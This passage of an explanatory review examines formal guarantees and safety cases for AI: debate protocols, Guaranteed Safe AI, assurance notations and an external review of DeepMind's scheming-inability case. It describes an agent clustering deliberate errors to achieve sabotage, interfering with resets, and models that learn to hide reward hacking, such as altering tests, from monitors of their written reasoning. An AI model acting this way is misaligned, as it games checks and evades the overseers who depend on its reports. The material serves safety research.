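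The theorem also requires training to come extremely close to the best possible play. Suppose ρ is 4 and a debate has three levels. The theorem then guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if she knows all the answers she needs on all but about one question in 25,600, and her arguments are stable just as often. Each player's reward must also be within 0.00004 of the best available, on a scale from −1 to 1.

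Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence that training can reach an equilibrium is weak. Fast methods exist for games small enough to list every strategy in a table, but debates between language models are too large for that.

Researchers have only begun to study debate as a learning problem. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, note that earlier theory mostly analyses the debate game and ignores how the debaters are trained. In their model, the debaters have to learn the judge's standards from verdicts. They found cases in which opposing debaters cannot learn the right answers but cooperating debaters would, after a fixed number of mistakes.

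They also found that in some problems, debaters who make at most *d* mistakes when the judge is always right can make a number proportional to *d* × *k* when the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels eventually lead to only slightly more than *k* mistakes. These are worst cases, so they do not show that debate training usually amplifies judges' errors, but a safety case could not rule out such amplification just by showing that judges rarely err.

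### Errors that a model could place deliberately

Even a correct limit on the average error rate may not prevent sabotage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, an average of one per run, and sabotage takes ten bad actions in the same run. If errors occur independently, the chance of sabotage in any given run is about one in nine million. But an agent that behaves perfectly in nine runs and takes ten bad actions in the tenth has the same average error rate. The certificates that shared random noise had the same weakness, though their errors would cluster by bad luck, whereas a model might cluster its errors on purpose.

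Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent makes its errors where the judges cannot notice them and that every error does as much harm as possible. Their argument then depends on two claims, that sabotage requires more bad actions than the agent can take in one run and that the reset stops the agent from continuing a plan in the next run.

To support this, they propose calculating the expected number of bad actions. In the example above, that number is one, but the agent can take ten bad actions in a single run. The developer would also have to limit how unevenly errors can be spread across runs. Buhl and colleagues list further ways the argument could fail. The agent might interfere with the reset, or separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same model. The agent might also write papers that mislead readers without containing a false statement.

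### A guarantee for each question

The theorem about prover-estimator debate holds only on average over questions, so Alice could still be wrong every time on a rare but important kind of question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol with a guarantee for each question.

Alice again divides her claim into smaller ones, and she now has to state whether each is true. Bob can object that her conclusion depends too delicately on them, and if he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues with that claim.

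Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her conclusion, and that a majority would be enough to establish it. If the conclusion is false, she wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers in her favour. If Bob randomly picks one of the papers she counted, his chance of picking a wrongly counted one is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. If Alice counts only 50 of 99 papers in her favour, a single error would remove her majority, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 1/50. He may then object that her argument is too fragile.

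With *d* levels and a limit of ρ on how delicate each step may be, a wrong answer loses with probability

$$\Pr(\text{Alice loses})\ge\frac{1}{\rho^d}.$$

For ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/64, so about 190 debates would expose a wrong answer with 95% probability. Checking every claim in a full tree with 99 branches at each step would take about 970,000 judgments.

Obfuscation does not help Alice here, because Bob never has to know where the flaw is. The limit also holds for any strategy Alice might use, so it does not depend on whether her training succeeded. This substantially strengthens a safety case, but someone has to run enough debates about an answer before relying on it.

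The theorem still assumes that human judges answer the final small question correctly. If they are consistently wrong about a subject, a model can give wrong answers on it without losing. People must also be able to confirm that the smaller claims support the larger one as Alice says. The protocol still cannot efficiently settle arguments in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future system might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for the rest.

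Li, Xun and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. All earlier theoretical work on debate had treated judgment this way.

A developer may need more than correct answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can argue honestly and follow the rules but still reveal information they should not.

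### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a more direct use of proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
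- A *verifier* provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a proved limit on the probability that it does not.

The water tank that Mitsch and Platzer verified is a small example. Its world model is the rule that the water level changes at the chosen rate of flow, its specification is that the tank never overflows, and its verifier is a theorem prover. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to AI systems with far more varied effects.

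Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, not about the physical world. He argued that the most serious AI threats involve systems too complex to model precisely enough for a proof. For instance, proving that a DNA synthesis machine never makes anything dangerous would require a model of what DNA sequences do in the human body. Even with a good model, people would need accurate measurements of the conditions in which the system starts. Dickson also doubted that AI would provide such models and measurements soon enough to help.

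He also objects that a proof about a physical device does not show that a particular device matches the description, or that nobody has altered it since the last inspection. With a program, anyone can recheck the proof on their own copy.

Proponents reply that the guarantee was always relative to the world model, a point Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, made in a 2025 response to critics. A model can cover one limited task instead of describing the whole world exactly. It can also state probabilities and assume the worst where knowledge is missing, much as engineers do when they design bridges and aircraft. To address tampering, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects interference.

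Both sides accept that a proof is about a model, but they disagree about whether good enough models are possible. The replies are convincing for narrow tasks, because researchers have already proved useful results about aircraft and ground robots. For open-ended tasks, Dickson seems to have the better argument at present. Even the simulated car that Bohrer and colleagues monitored failed its physical check about two-thirds of the time on fast curves, and a car is much easier to model than a human body. A world model that assumes the worst could also forbid most useful actions, much as an overly large safety margin made a wheeled vehicle turn away from its target.

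### Training pressure on written reasoning

A safety argument without a theorem can also depend on an assumption that a change in training makes false. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it, often with the help of another model, to catch *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score through an unintended shortcut. For example, a coding model might change the tests so that its faulty program passes. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, presents this monitoring as a promising alternative to having people check everything a model does.

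Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the reasoning continues to reveal what the model is doing. If training penalises a model for writing about shortcuts, the model may stop writing about them and still take them. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports OpenAI's finding that, under enough pressure, models learned to keep their intentions out of their written reasoning and still hacked their rewards.

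Google measured a similar effect in a small training run that put pressure directly on the model's written reasoning and was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

The share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. A developer who counted only mentions would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

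The broken assumption was that training neither rewards nor penalises what the model writes in its reasoning. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run, so reading its reasoning still had some use, though it had been an incomplete check even at the start. But any measurement of its reliability made before the run would no longer have been accurate afterwards. Developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning therefore have to check which parts of the training program have access to that text.

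## Recording in a safety case which guarantees still hold

After developers check an assumption, someone has to record the result where later engineers will look for it, which for critical systems is the safety case. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind them: regulators set goals, and the companies that build or run a system decide how to meet them and argue that they have done so. This suits a fast-changing technology because companies can use methods that no rule covers yet. But an assumption in the argument can become false without anyone updating the document.

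### Where the notations put assumptions

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes a notation named after these three parts. Another common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), began at the University of York in the early 1990s and represents the argument as a diagram of linked boxes.

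Suppose a hospital wants to publish a model trained on patient records. In GSN, the hospital's main claim, or "goal", might be that the model reveals little about any one patient. A "strategy" box below it would give the basis for the argument, a proof of differential privacy, and a second goal would be that training had an ε of at most 1.96. A "solution", GSN's term for a reference to evidence, would cite the output of the privacy accountant, the software that calculated ε. The proof's assumption that records enter the batches independently would go in an oval next to the strategy.

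SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An assumption applies to the whole argument below the box the author attaches it to. The author need not repeat it, which keeps the diagram simple, but someone who reads only a lower part may miss it. The core notation also has no link from an assumption to evidence. To show that its program draws batches independently, the hospital has to turn the assumption into a goal and support it like any other claim.

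GSN has a separate "context" box for definitions and limits. Graydon found that the definitions of this box can be interpreted in several ways, so readers who understand it differently may be too confident in the main claim. For example, if the hospital wrote "Poisson subsampling" in a context box, one reader might take it as a description of the program and another as a condition that somebody still has to check.

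Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, uses a stricter form of CAE. Each step of the argument should come close to a logical implication:

$$\text{side-claim}\land\text{subclaims}\Rightarrow\text{parent claim}.$$

The side-claim states a condition under which the step works. In the hospital's case, the subclaim is that the accountant calculated an ε of 1.96, and the side-claim is that the program draws batches the way the accountant assumes. Together they imply that training satisfied the guarantee. The hospital may leave the side-claim as an assumption, but must mark it as one and justify it.

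Assurance 2.0 also separates what a piece of evidence measures from what it shows. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, suggest judging this with a measure such as

$$\log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \lnot C)},$$

where *E* is the evidence, *C* is the claim and ¬*C* means that the claim is false. Authors can estimate the two probabilities roughly or just think about which is larger. The accountant would print 1.96 whether the program drew its batches independently or shuffled them, because it never looks at the batches. The two probabilities are therefore equal and the measure is zero, so the printout is no evidence that the assumption holds.

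### Doubts that the authors have to answer

A *defeater* is a recorded reason why a claim might be false or its support might fail. In Assurance 2.0, developers and reviewers can attach one to any part of a safety case. It may start as a vague suspicion that something is missing. Someone then investigates it and records the result in a small, separate argument.

If the doubt was justified, the safety case's authors have to change the safety case and perhaps the system. If it was a false alarm, they refute it and can keep the refutation for later readers with the same worry. They may also accept a defeater as a residual risk, but only if they judge the risk small enough and record why. Until they do one of these, the doubted claim counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the main one.

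Under these rules, a claim can be true, false or unsupported. If a subclaim is false, the claim above it normally becomes unsupported, not false, because knowing that *A* implies *B* and that *A* is false does not establish whether *B* is true. Likewise, a program that violates an assumption of its safety proof may still be safe. "Unsupported" is therefore the natural label for an unproved guarantee, and "false" for a refuted one. A weakened guarantee has no label, so whoever writes the safety case has to replace the original claim with a weaker one, such as one with a larger ε, and argue for that.

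In 2024, the software for Assurance 2.0 could not yet handle false claims. It also treats every step of an argument as sound until someone challenges it by attaching a defeater, so a safety case can look complete only because nobody has challenged it. GSN has a similar way to record challenges, but according to Bloomfield and colleagues, it leaves the practitioner to decide how a successful challenge affects the rest of the argument and whether to keep the challenge in the final version.

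### Keeping the claims tied to the system

A safety case can go out of date when somebody replaces a file. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes attaching every safety claim to the exact file it describes. Each claim has six fields: a standard name for the property, a written description, the measurement method, the result, the evidence and the context. In one example, an image classifier scores 0.85 under a standard set of attacks. The evidence field links to the test log and contains a *hash* of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The context field names the type of network, the dataset and the software version.

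Software then uses fixed rules to calculate claims about the combined system. Suppose a chatbot looks up answers in 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate, and someone adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate. The new figure is

$$\frac{0.95\times 8000+0.80\times 2000}{10000}=0.92.$$

That rule is ordinary arithmetic, but others need a proof. When two classifiers vote, Zhao suggests using the lower of their robustness scores as a conservative value, but the true score can be lower than both. For example, one classifier might withstand attacks on 80% of images (a score of 0.8) and the other on 60% (0.6), with only 40% of images in both groups. On every other image, an attacker can fool at least one classifier and cause a tie or a wrong answer. The true score could therefore be as low as 0.4, while the software would have recorded an unproven guarantee of 0.6.

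When a file changes, the software rechecks only the claims that depend on it, and it can block a release that breaks a safety rule. It can also respond to measurements after release. In Zhao's example, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5%. The software alerts the engineers when the rate reaches 3% and restores the previous version when it exceeds 4%. Zhao demonstrated the framework using a prototype and only this chatbot, and calls the result a proof of concept.

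AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, describes a less automated kind of dynamic safety case, which people revise and consult throughout development. In one hypothetical use, engineers could consult it when deciding whether to train a model to refuse certain requests. In another, a response team could check whether it already covered a newly published way around the model's safeguards. Under UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, road data prompt similar checks of the safety case.

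For verified software, Kobeissi recommends that developers document the verification boundary (where their proofs stop), run the proofs automatically whenever the code changes, and tell users clearly what the proofs cover. Kobeissi also sorts boundary failures into five types and offers a simple audit method for finding them. The work draws on real products, the Cryspen and Amazon libraries. Running every proof automatically would probably have exposed the false statement about 12-bit numbers in libcrux.

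The three proposals would catch different problems. Zhao's hashes would reveal that someone had replaced a model, but they would usually miss a change to the code that forms training batches, because that code is usually not in the model file. An automatic proof check would detect an invalid proof, but not a valid proof that describes a different sampler from the one in use.

### What outside reviewers could not find

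In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, this would require the model to be both very skilled at stealth and aware of its own situation, and tests suggest that it lacks at least one of these abilities.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) used Assurance 2.0 to examine this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months and had only limited contact with DeepMind. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's release or had written it as research. They also could not tell whether the case covered honest mistakes, or people who misuse a scheming model. DeepMind had not defined "severe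 harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The description of the system was incomplete too. The reviewers did not know whether "the model" included any surrounding tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The safety case covered "internal deployment" but did not specify which teams would use the model, for what purpose or under what supervision. Google has about 185,000 employees, so these details could greatly affect the risk. The reviewers also had no hazard analysis, although DeepMind may have had an unpublished one. DeepMind itself had listed several defeaters and expected its argument to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

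The safety case also did not specify what evidence would invalidate it. Barrett and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem because the argument relies on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers want them to have. For example, a model that understands its situation better is often more useful. DeepMind makes a related assumption in its description of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It sets a warning threshold for each critical level of dangerous ability, and if a model stays below the threshold in testing, it assumes that no model it develops before the next scheduled test will reach the critical level. The Ariane 5 project made the same kind of inference when it relied on a routine that had been safe on the previous rocket.

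The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended. They also praised the company for publishing an argument that was unusually clear about its structure and some of its weaknesses. Most developers have published less for outsiders to criticise.

### What developers have to disclose

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, the policies that describe how they manage dangerous capabilities. However, a framework can call for a safety case without requiring a good one. In January 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that none of the company or national frameworks they had examined mentioned separate guards or layered defences for weakly assured components. The frameworks relied on weaker methods, such as having testers attack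 the model and then adjusting it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses assumptions more directly. Developers who sign it agree to explain why they consider a model's most serious risks acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Such a description is close to the statement that Barrett and colleagues could not find in DeepMind's safety case.

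### The danger of paperwork

Feakins and colleagues think most safety cases for advanced AI start too late. These cases typically justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests have not found dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers also test their planes, but their safety argument covers decisions made throughout development. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when a project begins and maintain it until the system goes out of service.

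This criticism matters for formal guarantees because developers take many shortcuts during training. A safety case that covers only the finished model may have no place to record that a program shuffled its batches, or that a penalty affected the model's written reasoning. The safety case sketch based on debate is a partial exception, since two of its four main claims concern training. Some of the work that Feakins and colleagues criticise deliberately covers only deployment decisions, and notes that others could adapt it to training.

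Feakins and colleagues also object to arguments that skip a step. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Such an argument would have to explain, for instance, why a model that fails a set of test tasks would also fail at a real attack. Without it, readers cannot see which assumptions they are accepting.

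An older objection is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. The people who write them usually want to show that a system is safe, so they may look for evidence that supports this and produce a document that nobody uses to improve safety. The official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan highlighted this danger. Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a method of regulation. Industries have adopted them mainly because they seem sensible. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

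Habli and colleagues reply that a safety case is a way of thinking about and managing safety, and becomes mere paperwork when an organisation adopts the document without the mindset. Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case already requires people to collect evidence about risks throughout development. These replies are hard to test because supporters can blame any failure on the wrong mindset.

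Defeaters and outside reviews are more concrete remedies for confirmation bias. Barrett and colleagues tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and they raised concerns that DeepMind had not. This suggests that a published argument helps outsiders find gaps, though it does not prove that safety cases prevent accidents. The review took about four person-months, which is a long time for companies that release models every few months.

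### A record for shuffled training

The hospital's privacy claim shows what a useful entry might contain. Suppose its program shuffled the records into 10,000 batches and went through them once, with noise level σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The privacy accountant computed an ε of 1.96 on the assumption of independent draws.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Theorem | Training with independently drawn batches has an ε of at most 1.96 |
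| Assumption | Every record enters every batch with the same probability, independently of all other records and batches |
| Shortcut | The program shuffles the records and cuts them into equal batches |
| Status | Refuted for an ε of 1.96, weakened to an ε of 11 |
| Evidence | A calculation by Chua and colleagues that ε is above 10.99 with shuffling, and their proof that shuffling is never less private than a fixed order, for which ε is about 11 |
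| Owner | The engineer responsible for the code that forms the batches |
| Trigger for review | A change to that code, the noise or the number of steps, or a new result about shuffling |

None of the proposals uses exactly this table, but each field has a counterpart in at least one of them. Assurance 2.0 lets authors reuse a general argument for a method if they check that its conditions hold in the new case, and the first two rows record that check. The shortcut row corresponds to a defeater that turned out to be justified. The evidence row matches the evidence included in Zhao's claims, and the owner row matches the GSN standard's references to the owners of arguments. The trigger row supplies what Barrett and colleagues found missing from DeepMind's safety case.

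The status row has two parts because each status applies to a particular claim. If the hospital wants the stronger guarantee, it can retrain the model with independent draws.

Before 2024, the status would have been "unproved". Researchers knew that the shuffling program did not match the proof, but they had not yet shown how wrong the reported ε could be. New calculations then changed the status to "refuted", although the hospital's program had not changed. An engineer who maintains the code would notice a change to it but could easily miss a new paper, so the hospital might need a second owner who follows the research.

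The entry for the theorem should also name the version of the paper, because a later version may correct an error, as happened with the paper on prover-estimator debate.

### When a mathematical hypothesis turns out to be false

Some theorems depend on mathematical statements that nobody has proved. One of these statements was the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which involves at most three of the variables. There are 2ⁿ possible choices. The hypothesis said that, in the worst case, every method of solving the problem needs a time of at least about

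$$2^{\delta n}$$

for some fixed δ greater than zero.

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis by finding a faster method. Aaronson (2026) gives its running time as roughly

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right).$$

The square root in this formula keeps growing with *n*, so for large enough problems the new method takes less time than 2^(δn), however small δ is. Lance Fortnow covered the result in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on *Computational Complexity*, his blog with Gasarch (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026).

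Many researchers had used the hypothesis to prove theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, no fast method exists for this problem". These theorems are still true, but because the hypothesis is false, they no longer imply anything about the problems, just as the refrigerator theorem implied nothing once the customer had put a toaster inside. For many of these problems, the claim that no fast method exists is now unproved. If someone can translate a problem into 3-SAT while increasing its size by at most a fixed factor, the claim is false for that problem, because the new method solves it faster too.

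The practical effect may be small. By Aaronson's formula, the exponent in the running time grows more slowly per added variable as the problem gets larger, but halving that rate would require raising *n* to the fourth power, for example from a thousand variables to a trillion. A system that relied on the difficulty of a moderately large problem might therefore have lost its proof without becoming noticeably easier to attack.

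Encryption schemes also rely on unproved assumptions. The homomorphic schemes, for instance, assume that nobody can feasibly find the secret key from equations that contain small random errors. The refutation does not by itself disprove this assumption, but a better method for solving such equations could. In a record like the hospital's, the assumption would go in the assumption row, and news of a better method would trigger a review.

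In October 2026, a guarantee could lose its support without any change to the system it covered. File hashes would have stayed the same, and runtime monitors would have detected nothing unusual. Under Assurance 2.0, a marked assumption counts as true until someone attaches a defeater, so a safety case that relied on the hypothesis would have looked complete until someone who had heard the news changed it.
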